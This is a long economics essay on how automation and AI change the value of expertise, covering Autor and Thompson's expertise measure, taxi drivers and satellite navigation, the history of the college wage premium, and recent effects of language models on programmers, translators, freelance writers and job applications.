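To test the idea on other occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of how much expertise a task requires. They assume specialists develop their own words for things they discuss often and other people rarely do. A task description that contains such words probably describes expert work.

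Their word scores come from a guide that educators compiled in 1995 from 60,000 samples of school and college reading. Each word has a frequency index:

SFI = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

Here U is how often the word occurs per million words, adjusted downward if it occurs in only a few subjects. "Elasticity" is a specialist's word because it appears mostly in economics, while "pernicious" is uncommon but appears in many fields. "Color" has an index of 61 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100, so that rarer words get higher scores, then average the scores over the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation. One unit on the final scale is one standard deviation across occupations in 1980.

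Some of the scores are odd. "Makes beds" gets a sensibly low −10.9, but singing a cappella gets 11.3 and monitoring the movements of aircraft only 4.2. The word "mop" is rare enough in print to look like a specialist term. Autor and Thompson limit such mistakes with a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders knew. Executives get low scores because their task descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency." Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, although they earn less than half as much.

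The word guide's age may be a more serious problem. Operating punchcard machines scores 11.3, perhaps partly because few people still wrote about punchcards when educators compiled the guide. Placing products to attract "online traffic" scores 4.9, probably because "online" was still rare in 1995. Obsolete and very new tasks may therefore both look more expert than they were.

Even so, the scores are clearly related to pay. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018 (strictly, these are log points). Adjusting for workers' education and the broad type of occupation reduces these differences to about 7% and 13%. The evidence is weaker within occupations. In a 2008 survey of 1,295 workers, those who described their duties in more specialised words earned slightly more than others in the same occupation with similar education, but the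 difference could easily have been due to chance.

Autor and Thompson also measured how jobs had changed by comparing task descriptions from two government guides to occupations, published in 1977 and 2018. The guides rarely describe the same task in the same words, so Autor and Thompson used a language model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as retained if it had a close enough match in the 2018 guide, and as removed if it didn't. A 2018 task without a match in the 1977 guide counted as added. They decided how close a match had to be after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

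File clerks, for example, still sort documents and put them in cabinets, so the method counts those tasks as retained. It counts keypunching data onto cards as removed and typing data into a computer as added. The removed tasks had low scores, so losing them raised the occupation's average by 0.23 standard deviations. The added task also had a low score and reduced the average by 0.28, so the average barely changed overall. Arguably, entering data on cards and entering it into a computer are the same task done with different machines. The method is probably better at measuring large changes in a job than small ones, although occupations with many added tasks also gained more new job titles in census records.

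### Pay and jobs in 303 occupations

With these measures, Autor and Thompson compared 303 occupations, which cover almost all civilian jobs in the United States, between 1980 and 2018. They fitted this equation:

change in ln(wage) = α + β₁ × (change in expertise) + β₂ × (change in number of tasks) + (broad occupation group) + error

They then fitted the same equation with employment in place of wages. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

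| | Effect on log pay | Effect on log employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by one standard deviation | +0.175 (0.047) | −0.51 (0.20) |
| Number of tasks rises by 100% | +0.334 (0.123) | +1.43 (0.52) |

When an occupation gained tasks, its pay and employment tended to rise, as they would if employers wanted more of its work. When its tasks became more expert, pay tended to rise and employment tended to fall, as they would if fewer people could do the job. The second pattern is the main evidence for the theory, because a change in demand alone should move pay and employment in the same direction.

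The effects are modest for most occupations. If an occupation's expertise rose by 0.1 standard deviations a decade, the estimates imply that its pay grew about 1.75% more per decade than it otherwise would have, or 7% more over the 38 years. The average American job gained less than a tenth of that much expertise. Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the differences in wage growth between occupations, so most of those differences had other causes or came from changes in expertise that the measure missed.

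These are also correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore looked at what would have happened to each occupation if it had lost all its routine tasks and nothing else had changed. They used a language model to classify tasks as routine or not, and agreed with 89 of the 100 classifications they checked by hand. About half of all tasks were routine in 1977 and about a third in 2018. Routine tasks made up 66% of the tasks removed and 17% of those added.

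In *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides on the same research, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with payroll clerks. The two had similar pay in 1980, at the 28th and 33rd percentiles. Removing every routine task would have raised the accounting clerks' expertise by about two standard deviations and lowered the payroll clerks' by about the same amount. Across occupations, each standard deviation of predicted gain was associated with about 5% more wage growth. The prediction uses only the 1977 task descriptions, so later changes in pay could not have influenced it. But jobs with easy routine tasks may have differed from other jobs in ways that also affected their later pay.

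The corresponding result for employment is fragile. Across 300 occupations, the predicted gain in expertise had almost no relationship with employment (−0.016, with a standard error of 0.040). The estimate became ten times larger (−0.163) and statistically significant after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically (telephone operators, lathe operators, and some operators of textile and office machines). Trade and automation had probably eliminated most of those jobs, whereas in the model every job contains some work that machines cannot do. The test also leaves out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because all their 1977 tasks were routine and there would have been no other tasks left to measure. It is therefore most useful for occupations that machines changed rather than nearly eliminated.

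The slides also give figures for proofreaders and taxi drivers. The table puts them beside the two kinds of clerk.

| Occupation | Change in jobs, 1980–2018 | Change in real hourly pay, 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | −32% | +39% |
| Proofreaders | −60% | +44% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | +249% | +16% |
| Other occupations | +49% | +20% |

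### Taxi drivers and satellite navigation

In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson uses taxi driving as an example of a job that lost its expert task. He says drivers once stood out for their deep knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation automated that knowledge, and the result was "lower wages, but many more drivers."

The number of drivers certainly grew. It rose by 40% between 1980 and 2000, and by about another 150% between 2000 and 2018, when satellite navigation became common. The evidence for lower wages is much weaker. Taxi drivers' real hourly pay rose by nearly 4% between 2000 and 2018, compared with about 6% in other occupations. Their relative pay therefore fell by 2 or 3%. (The slide's heading gives 5%, which does not match the figures on its chart.)

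Such a small fall is surprising given how much the number of drivers grew. Demand for rides must have grown too, partly because ordering a car by phone was easier than looking for one on the street. The apps may also have kept drivers busier. A driver who charges $40 for each hour with a passenger, and has a passenger half the time, takes in $20 an hour. If fares fall by 20% but the driver has a passenger 62.5% of the time, the driver still takes in $20 an hour.

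Ride-hailing arrived in the same period, which is a larger problem for Thompson's explanation. Many cities had limited the number of taxi licences, which kept people out of the trade however well they knew the streets. Uber, which began service in 2010, let people carry passengers in their own cars without a taxi licence. Deighton-Smith, in an OECD paper, writes that ride-hailing companies effectively overturned long-standing limits on supply in many markets. The slides have no figure between 2000 and 2018, so they don't show how many drivers had joined before Uber appeared.

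### Navigation or licence limits?

Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), in *Drivers of Disruption*, come closest to separating the effects of ride-hailing from those of navigation devices. Uber entered American cities at different times, so they compared what happened to drivers in cities with Uber and in cities that did not yet have it. Drivers in all these cities could use the same navigation devices, so differences between the cities should mainly reflect ride-hailing.

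The number of salaried taxi drivers did not fall after Uber arrived, and may have risen. According to a summary by the Oxford Martin School (2017), where Frey worked, the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50% compared with cities without Uber, and salaried drivers' wages fell by about 10%. Fortune (2017) reports that Berger and his colleagues thought higher earnings among Uber drivers made up for this loss across the market. Those earnings would not have helped a salaried driver who stayed in the same job.

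The 10% fall in salaried drivers' wages is several times larger than the 2 or 3% fall in all taxi drivers' relative pay between 2000 and 2018. The two figures cover different groups and years, but ride-hailing alone could account for the pay that salaried drivers lost. Its share of the growth in driver numbers is harder to determine. Even if every driver had been self-employed, a 50% rise would fall well short of the 150% rise after 2000. However, the study covers only 2009 to 2015, and Uber kept growing after that, so navigation may not explain all of the rest.

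New Zealand removed its limits on taxi licences in 1989 and Ireland did so in 2000, before satellite navigation was common. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Hire Authority* (2016) reports that passengers in places that abolished taxi restrictions, including these two countries and parts of the UK, generally got shorter waits and lower fares. The institute is a free-market think tank that wanted more such deregulation, and these findings cover passengers, not drivers' earnings. Still, they suggest that removing limits can bring in more taxis even when drivers have to find their own way.

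Navigation and ride-hailing also depended on each other. Uber could recruit people who barely knew a city because their phones gave them directions. Without navigation, fewer people would have signed up, or passengers would have had worse rides. The 50% rise that Berger and his colleagues found is therefore the effect of ride-hailing when satellite navigation was already available, and it might have been much smaller ten years earlier. None of these comparisons shows what effect navigation would have had if the licence limits had remained.

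London is in some ways a better place to look for the effect of navigation, because it does not cap the number of black cabs. Black-cab drivers must pass a test of the city's streets, which usually takes years of study. Private-hire drivers, including Uber's, do not have to pass it, but they can only take passengers who book in advance. That restriction mattered much less once people could book a car on their phones in seconds. So even in London, navigation and the new apps together eroded the black-cab drivers' advantage.

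The drivers' knowledge still seems to have been useful. *Developing and Deploying a Taxi Price Comparison Mobile App in the Wild* (2017) describes an app that compared black-cab and Uber fares in London. Many black-cab drivers told its developers that they did not use navigation software. The developers assumed that these drivers could find faster routes than mapping software, so they lowered their estimates of black-cab fares. One driver reported that his fares on several regular journeys were below the app's estimates. That is only one driver's experience, and he had a reason to show that black cabs were cheaper than the app suggested.

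Drivers can earn little extra for knowing a faster route if passengers are content with a slower, cheaper ride. Euronews (2018) reports that black-cab drivers' real incomes had stagnated as technology and the city's population changed. Mayclim, a driver with 26 years' experience, told Euronews that after all the years of study, new technology arrives and "your experience is worth nothing." He had pushed his sons to go to college instead of becoming taxi drivers.

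## University degrees, which spread and kept much of their premium

College degrees have held their value much better than knowledge of London's streets. Paul Douglas, who later tried to explain the fall in American office pay, expected in 1926 that white-collar workers would keep losing their old advantage until "eventually there will be no surplus left." Goldin and Katz, who quote Douglas, estimated how much more American college graduates earned than people who stopped after high school, adjusting for factors such as experience, sex and race. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

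| Year | College premium | Share of all earnings paid to college-educated workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 89% | 7% (Iowa only) |
| 1940 | 65% | 17% |
| 1950 | 37% | 17% |
| 1960 | 49% | 23% |
| 1970 | 59% | 30% |
| 1980 | 48% | 39% |
| 1990 | 72% | 51% |
| 2000 | 82% | 57% |
| 2005 | 86% | 58% |

The last column counts half of the workers who went to college without completing a four-year degree.

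Douglas was right for about 25 years. The premium fell by more than half between 1915 and 1950, fluctuated until 1980, and had almost returned to its 1915 level by 2005. Over those 90 years, the relative supply of college-educated workers grew about 13-fold. If demand had stayed constant, that increase would have eliminated the premium even with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 4. The 1915 figure is the least reliable in the series because it is based on the pay of young men in one state. Unlike shorthand courses, universities can change what they teach, so a degree also certified different skills in 2005 than in 1915.

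### The race between graduates and demand

Goldin and Katz describe these changes as a race between technology, which keeps raising demand for educated workers, and education, which keeps increasing their supply. The table shows approximate annual growth, with σ = 1.64.

| Period | Relative supply | Relative demand | Wage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–1940 | +3.2% | +2.3% | −0.6% |
| 1940–1960 | +2.6% | +1.8% | −0.5% |
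| 1960–1980 | +3.8% | +3.7% | 0.0% |
| 1980–2005 | +2.0% | +3.5% | +0.9% |

The premium rose after 1980 because the supply of graduates grew only about half as fast as in the previous twenty years, while growth in demand slowed only slightly. Autor and colleagues attribute the slowdown in supply to stalled gains in schooling. Americans born in 1951 had spent almost six more years in education than those born in 1876, but schooling hardly increased among people born over the next 15 years. If supply had kept growing at its earlier pace and demand had grown as it did, the premium in 2005 would have been about 41% instead of 86%.

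Goldin and Katz infer demand from supply and pay, so their result depends on σ. Autor and colleagues followed the premium up to 2017, when it had reached about 96%. They attribute 62% of its faster growth after 1979 to slower growth in supply. If σ were 4 instead of the 1.62 they use, slower supply growth would explain only about a quarter of it, and faster growth in demand would be the main cause.

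Unions and wage laws may explain some of what looks like changing demand for graduates. In the late 1970s many union contracts raised pay automatically with inflation, which helped workers without degrees. In the 1980s unions lost members and the minimum wage fell behind prices, which probably widened the pay gap between graduates and other workers again.

The model also implies that demand for graduates has grown more slowly since the early 1990s, when computers were spreading through offices. Autor and colleagues call this puzzling. Goldin and Katz suggest that demand stayed strong for people with postgraduate degrees or degrees from selective universities but weakened for other graduates. Later figures fit this suggestion. Between 1980 and 2017, the gain in pay from a year of college rose from about 8% to 15%, while the gain from a year of postgraduate study rose from 7% to 19%.

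### Technology that follows the supply of skill

In Goldin and Katz's account, demand for graduates grows independently of supply. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 1998 that it partly depends on supply. Suppose a piece of software costs $10 million to develop, only graduates can use it, and each user brings in $100. The developer loses money in a country with 50,000 graduates and makes a large profit in a country with a million. As more people get degrees, inventors have more reason to make tools for them, and those tools raise demand for graduates.

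The same can happen when firms choose between existing technologies. Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2018), in *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change*, set out a simple version of a later model of Acemoglu's. Firms switch to a technology that suits skilled workers when

G(S, U, new) − G(S, U, old) > c(new) − c(old)

Here G is output with S skilled and U unskilled workers, and c is the cost of the technology. The left side grows as S grows, because each skilled worker adds more under the new technology. At first, extra graduates only compete with each other and their pay falls. Once there are enough of them to make the new technology worthwhile, firms adopt it and graduates' pay jumps. Their pay can end up higher or lower than it began, depending on whether the technology raises it by more than competition lowered it. In the simplest version of Acemoglu's model of invention, more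 graduates eventually raise the premium if σ is above 2, so the disagreement over whether σ is nearer 1.6 or 4 matters here too.

The sequence of events in the United States fits Acemoglu's theory. The relative supply of graduates grew by about 5% a year in the 1970s, faster than in any other decade after 1940, and their premium fell. In the 1980s demand for them grew faster than in any of those decades, and the premium rose sharply. But unions were also declining in the 1980s, so the sequence alone is weak evidence for the theory.

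### New colleges in Norway

Norway had only four universities in the mid-1960s, and its parliament decided to open small colleges around the country. Carneiro and colleagues studied 15 municipalities that got a new college between 1967 and 1981. The colleges taught mainly two- and three-year courses and did almost no research, so if local firms became more advanced, the graduates were probably the reason. After eight years, the average college's enrollment equaled a quarter of the area's 1970 college-educated workforce.

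Carneiro and colleagues compared each of these municipalities with a weighted mix of places in the same part of Norway that had no new college. They set the weights so that the mix had followed the same path as the municipality in the five years before its college opened.

Ten years after the opening, the college-educated share of workers under 35 had risen by nearly four percentage points more than in the comparison areas. Graduates' pay relative to other workers' also rose, and after 15 years it was about 10 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Older graduates gained before younger ones, probably because the new graduates were young and could not easily take the older graduates' jobs.

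Pay could have risen for reasons unrelated to technology, so Carneiro and colleagues also looked at factories' output. They estimated that the gap between what a skilled and an unskilled worker added to output widened by about 40 percentage points, four times as much as the gap in pay. They think Norway's centralised wage bargaining kept pay from rising as fast as productivity. Firms in the college towns increased spending on research and development by more than 80% compared with firms elsewhere.

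The study has some weaknesses. The government wanted the colleges to help stagnating regions, and if it also helped those regions in other ways, the estimated effects of the colleges would include the effects of that help. The research surveys began after the first college had opened and covered mostly larger firms. To separate the effects of supply and technology, Carneiro and colleagues had to assume that firms did not change their technology for the first two years, although assuming three or four years gave similar answers.

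The pay gains also occurred only where the new college taught science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Six of the 15 colleges taught none of these, and in those places the number of young graduates rose but their relative pay hardly changed. The subjects taught may explain the difference, or colleges may have offered engineering where local industry was already prepared to use it.

### Why British graduates' pay did not fall

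In Britain the share of people with degrees rose from 11% in 1993 to about three times that in 2016. Blundell, Green and Jin (*The UK as a Technological Follower*, 2021) compared graduates' median hourly pay with that of people who had left education with reasonable exam results at 16 or somewhat higher qualifications. The ratio stayed almost flat over those 23 years. If everyone without a degree counts as unskilled, the supply of graduates relative to other workers roughly quadrupled. With constant demand, that implies a 29% fall in the ratio even if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 4.

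Blundell and colleagues checked whether changes in who went to university had hidden a fall in the premium. The ratio was flat for men and women separately, and for UK nationals alone. Changes in ability are harder to rule out. Expansion probably brought in less able students, which would lower graduates' average pay, but it also took the most able people out of the group without degrees, which would lower that group's average too. To estimate the largest fall that could have been hidden, Blundell and colleagues made extreme assumptions about which graduates would have gone to university anyway. They found that the premium could have fallen by at most about 5% between people born in the late 1960s and those born in the late 1970s, as the graduation rate rose from 16% to 34%. For people born in the late 1980s, the possible fall was about 15%.

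Walker and Zhu (2008), in *The college wage premium and the expansion of higher education*, had found that the degree premium fell only among the quarter of male graduates who earned least for their measured characteristics. Blundell and colleagues found that the lowest-paid people without degrees had caught up, while the gap between middle-paid and low-paid graduates had not changed. This suggests that the fall did not come from weaker students getting less valuable degrees.

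Their own explanation concerns how firms organise work. Decentralised firms let more people make decisions, rather than leaving them to a few managers, and this suits a workforce with more graduates. American firms had already developed decentralised organisation and the computer systems that supported it, and British firms could copy them once enough graduates were available.

Suppose a centralised firm employs one graduate and nine other workers, who together produce $220 an hour. A decentralised firm employs five of each, who together produce $300. If both kinds of firm break even, graduates must earn $40 an hour and others $20. A town with 1,000 workers, 100 of them graduates, has 100 centralised firms. If the number of graduates rises to 300, half the firms decentralise, and all the graduates find work at $40. Graduates' pay starts to fall only when there are more than 500 of them and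 no centralised firms are left.

Blundell and colleagues designed their model to produce a flat premium, so the flat premium is not evidence for it. They tested the model with a survey that asked workers how much control they had over their work. Control increased most in areas where the share of graduates rose most, and it increased more for less educated workers, as the model predicts, since graduates often made decisions already. To check that the graduates caused the change, rather than moving to areas where firms were already changing, Blundell and colleagues predicted each area's growth in graduates from the education of parents and the number of children living there in 1995.

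Blundell and colleagues reject the idea that Britain's graduates led to new inventions, because the technology already existed in the United States. The Norwegian results could also come from firms adopting what others had invented. Both studies therefore support the claim that firms change how they work when graduates become plentiful, but they don't test the more ambitious part of Acemoglu's argument, that a larger pool of graduates speeds up invention worldwide.

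### Degrees as a way of ranking people

Another explanation is that employers use degrees to decide whom to hire first. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that much of a qualification's value depends on other people not having it. He compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. The sociologist Randall Collins argued in *The Credential Society* (1979) that employers raise their requirements as qualifications become more common, even when the work has not changed, and that people learn most of what they need on the job.

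If Hirsch and Collins are right, the premium can rise without anyone becoming more productive. Suppose a town has 20 good jobs that pay $40 an hour and 80 ordinary jobs that pay $20, and employers fill the good jobs with graduates first. With 10 graduates, all of them get good jobs and so do 10 of the other 90 workers, whose average pay is $22.22. The premium is 80%. With 20 graduates, nobody else gets a good job and the premium rises to 100%. The premium falls once graduates outnumber the good jobs. With 40 graduates, half of them do ordinary work and the premium is 50%. The town's output is the same in all three cases, so the extra years of study are wasted.

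Many American graduates are in the position of those last 20. In the third quarter of 2026, 42.5% of recent graduates worked in occupations that typically do not require a degree, according to New York Fed figures in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a local news report. The New York Fed calls this underemployment and reported the same rate for the end of 2025, then the highest since 2020. Some of these jobs pay well, and some graduates move on to other work.

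The figure is also a poor test of whether employers are inflating their requirements, because it relies on a government survey of how much education each job needs. If employers begin to demand a degree for work that people used to do without one, respondents may start to describe the degree as necessary. Graduates in those jobs would no longer count as underemployed, even though they would be the people Collins was describing.

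The Norwegian study is better evidence against a pure ranking theory. After the new colleges opened, factories produced more per skilled worker and spent more on research, which should not have happened if the colleges had only moved their students up the queue. Carneiro and colleagues also found no change in the average scores of graduates and non-graduates on military intelligence tests, so the colleges do not seem to have just sorted people better by ability. In the OECD's tests of adults, more numerate people earned more than others with the same years of education, which suggests that employers pay for skill as well as for certificates.

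Some of the premium may still come from employers using degrees to rank applicants. An employer with 200 applicants for an office job may ask for a degree mainly to shorten the list, and if many employers do the same, people without degrees lose jobs they could do well. That would maintain the premium by lowering the pay of people without degrees. These studies do not separate the effect of skill from the effect of rank, so a student cannot tell from them how much a degree would still raise their pay if everyone else got one too.

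### Graduates' pay and jobs in 2026

The American premium is still large. In the second quarter of 2026, full-time workers aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree earned a median of $1,768 a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment* (2026). Those with only a high-school diploma earned $994, so graduates earned 78% more. This comparison doesn't adjust for experience or anything else, so it can't extend the series that ends in 2005.

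Despite the premium, many high-school graduates earned more than many university graduates. A quarter of university graduates earned less than $1,212 a week, while a quarter of high-school graduates earned more than $1,439.

The College Board (2026), which runs the SAT college entrance exam, estimates that people with a bachelor's degree earn about 60% more than high-school graduates before tax and 56% more after tax. A typical student who borrows the full cost of tuition and books and spends four years out of the labour force should still have caught up with high-school graduates financially by age 34. The College Board says the pre-tax premium has been stable for decades. Autor and colleagues likewise found that most of the increase in the premium since 1980 came before 2000.

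New graduates have nevertheless lost some of their advantage in finding work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *College graduate unemployment eases*. That was down from 5.7% at the end of 2025 but well above the 3.6% of March 2019. New graduates used to have lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole, but now they have higher unemployment. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dated the reversal to early 2019, before both the pandemic and ChatGPT, and found in June 2026 that the gap was the widest on record.

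Young people without degrees are a fairer comparison than the average worker, who is older and more experienced. Graduates still do better than this group, but by less than before. Cleveland Fed research, summarised by HR Dive, found that the gap in unemployment had been shrinking since 2008 and was 2.5 percentage points in the year to July 2025, close to a record low. Part of the narrowing may be due to young people without degrees leaving the labour force. Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* reports that the share of them working or looking for work fell by 2.6 points between 2006 and 2025, compared with 0.8 points for graduates. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the less educated group's record looks better than it is.

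Many new graduates blame AI, but Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, reports that economists are less sure. A New York Fed study covered by CBS News attributes most of the recent rise in youth unemployment to remote work, because managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, points to weak hiring in nearly every industry. It notes that the information sector, where one might expect AI to do the most damage, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

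Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work and AI was already common in offices. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by almost two percentage points but did not change this result. An average over all new graduates could still hide losses in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming.

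A lasting setback for new graduates would also take years to show up in the college premium, because the current 78% gap in weekly earnings mostly reflects people who left college long ago and already have careers.

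## Programming, translation and written prose since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone with an internet connection could then get a passable letter, translation or short computer program by asking for it. ChatGPT is a language model, an AI system that produces text and code from written instructions. By August 2025 more than half of working-age Americans had used such tools, according to a survey cited in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026). By comparison, the share of English grooms who could sign a marriage register took about 150 years to rise from 60% to nearly 100%. Those grooms had learned a skill. Language models have made writing, translation and programming common through simplification and automation rather than learning, since someone who asks a chatbot for a program usually still can't write one.

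### Programming

Long before ChatGPT, graduates in computer science, engineering and business started with a large pay lead over other graduates but soon lost much of it, according to *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020). The paper used nearly all online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly each occupation's skill requirements changed. An earlier version, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), found that the return to an applied science or technology degree fell by more than half in the first ten years of work.

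Deming and Noray describe pay growth as what workers gain by learning on the job minus what they lose as their skills go out of date. Suppose all graduates gain 5% a year from learning, but programmers lose 2% a year to obsolescence and those in a slow-changing job lose 1%. If programmers start on $60,000 and the others on $50,000, after ten years they earn about $80,600 and $74,000. The programmers' pay has risen every year, but their lead has shrunk from 20% to 9%.

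This kind of change favoured new graduates, who had just learned the tools employers wanted, but since 2022 young programmers have lost ground.

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at some companies. Anthropic disclosed in October that its Claude model had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of typing it. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports that in May, when Claude's share was just over 80%, engineers still chose what to work on, reviewed the changes and decided which to accept.

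These figures are hard to convert into productivity, partly because the company did not define a contribution and partly because 45 times as much code is certainly not 45 times as much useful software. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of 45 times the 2024 volume, engineers would still be writing 4.5 times as much code themselves as they did in 2024, which is implausible. If they wrote only as much as in 2024, Claude's share would be about 98%. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the share also depends on whether one counts small, single-use scripts. No one knows how to convert the share into a speed-up for engineers.

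Even a large gain in productivity need not reduce the number of programmers. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that cheaper software has led people to buy so much more of it that employment has grown. If each programmer produces k times as much and prices fall in proportion, then

jobs afterwards / jobs before = k^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. If productivity doubles and ε is 1.5, jobs increase by 41%. If ε is 0.5, they fall by 29%, much as bookkeeping jobs did. TPRI's argument relies on the past growth of software, and demand could become less elastic once businesses have most of the programs they want.

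The number of American programmers is still growing, but more slowly. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, studied occupations that involve a lot of programming, which make up about 3.7% of American workers. The Decoder reported the result as *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Crane and Soto found that slower growth in the industries that employ programmers did not explain the change. Something seems to have affected programmers in particular around the time ChatGPT appeared. AI is an obvious candidate, but another shock to programmers across industries at that time would have produced the same data.

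The slowdown has mainly affected young developers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which follows about 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP, shows that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by more than 20% since November 2022. The number of slightly older developers has fallen less, while the older groups have grown, including a rise of more than 20% among those aged 41 to 49. Weak hiring alone could cause much of the drop in the youngest group, because its members turn 26 and few new developers replace them.

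This fits Autor and Thompson's account of expertise. Junior programmers often start by writing small, well-specified pieces of code, which language models write well, while senior programmers decide what to build and judge whether it works. When models write the small pieces, beginners also lose work they used to learn from.

### Translation

Translators faced machine competition before 2022. Google released its translation service as a phone app in 2010. In 2017, translation became Google's first use of the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT was later built, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*.

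*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared areas of the United States with higher and lower use of Google Translate. The full study (Llanos-Paredes and Frey) covers 695 local labour markets. Areas with higher use had weaker translator employment after 2010. Employers' demand for foreign-language skills also fell in other jobs.

Places where people use translation software more may also differ in other ways, such as having more immigrants or international firms. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, which isolates the differences in use that come from an outside factor unlikely to affect translators directly. The result pointed in the same direction. Comparing local areas could still miss part of the effect, because translators can work for clients anywhere. If a Boston firm replaces a translator in Ohio with software, the job is lost in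 Ohio but the software is used in Boston.

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that Google Translate slowed the growth in the number of translators, but that the number has fallen markedly in the last five years. Translators' share of American employment is down almost 20% from its peak, and their pay has fallen relative to other workers'.

Both translators' pay and their numbers fell, which suggests that clients need less human translation. If software had only made translation easier to enter, the number of translators should have risen as pay fell, as happened with stock clerks. The official count may miss some newcomers, though, such as a shop assistant who uses a phone to answer a customer in Polish, which once required a Polish speaker.

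### Writing for clients

Writers who sell their work by the piece are especially exposed because clients can stop buying without dismissing anyone. Ole Teutloff and colleagues, in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), sorted job advertisements on a large freelance platform into 116 groups by the skill they required. After ChatGPT appeared, demand for skills it could replace, including writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50% relative to the earlier trend. Demand fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks.

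These figures count advertisements, so they don't show how much income writers lost. Some may have found clients elsewhere or written more for each remaining client. Still, researchers have found no comparable fall in employment among salaried office workers as a whole. When software drafts the marketing copy, an employee usually has other duties, but a freelancer hired to write it has nothing else to sell that client.

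### Cover letters

Employers also used to learn something about people from their writing. An employer may have little interest in a cover letter itself, but can learn from it whether an applicant writes clearly, understands the job and wants it enough to spend an hour applying. Economists call such a letter a signal. It works only if good applicants find it easier or more worthwhile to write than weak ones do.

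Suppose 20% of applicants are able to do a job well, and that 90% of them send a good letter, compared with 10% of the others. The chance that someone with a good letter is able is then

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 69%

Now suppose a language model lets everyone send a good letter. The chance becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%, the same as if the employer picked an applicant at random. Reading the letters no longer helps the employer choose. Anyone who sends a poor letter still risks rejection, so sending a good one has become much like a baseline skill.

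Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, compared job applications from before and after language models on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Galdin says in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* (Tuck School of Business) that a typical employer there gets around 60 applications within a few minutes. The study measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for someone who had sent a tailored application before language models, but not afterwards.

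They then built a model of the market to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers would hire the top fifth of workers by ability 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often. This simulates the extreme case, in which employers have found no other way to judge applicants.

Experiments have found smaller effects. A Columbia Business School study found that AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4 to 9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they gave more weight to high-quality letters that applicants had written themselves.

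Freelancer.com may be an unusually bad case, since employers there choose quickly and often know little about the applicant beyond the letter. A firm that interviews people and calls their former employers loses less when letters stop being useful. But references and past work favour people who have already had a job, so beginners may suffer more than others when employers rely on that evidence instead.

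Prose that is easy to produce therefore does not benefit everyone the way cheap books did. An employer gains nothing from 60 well-written cover letters if they make it harder to find the right person.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The broadest evidence that AI is affecting beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026). The paper uses ADP payroll records covering millions of Americans and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of their work a language model could speed up. Programming and customer service are in the most exposed group.

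They found no widespread job loss across the economy. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no similar gap among experienced workers.

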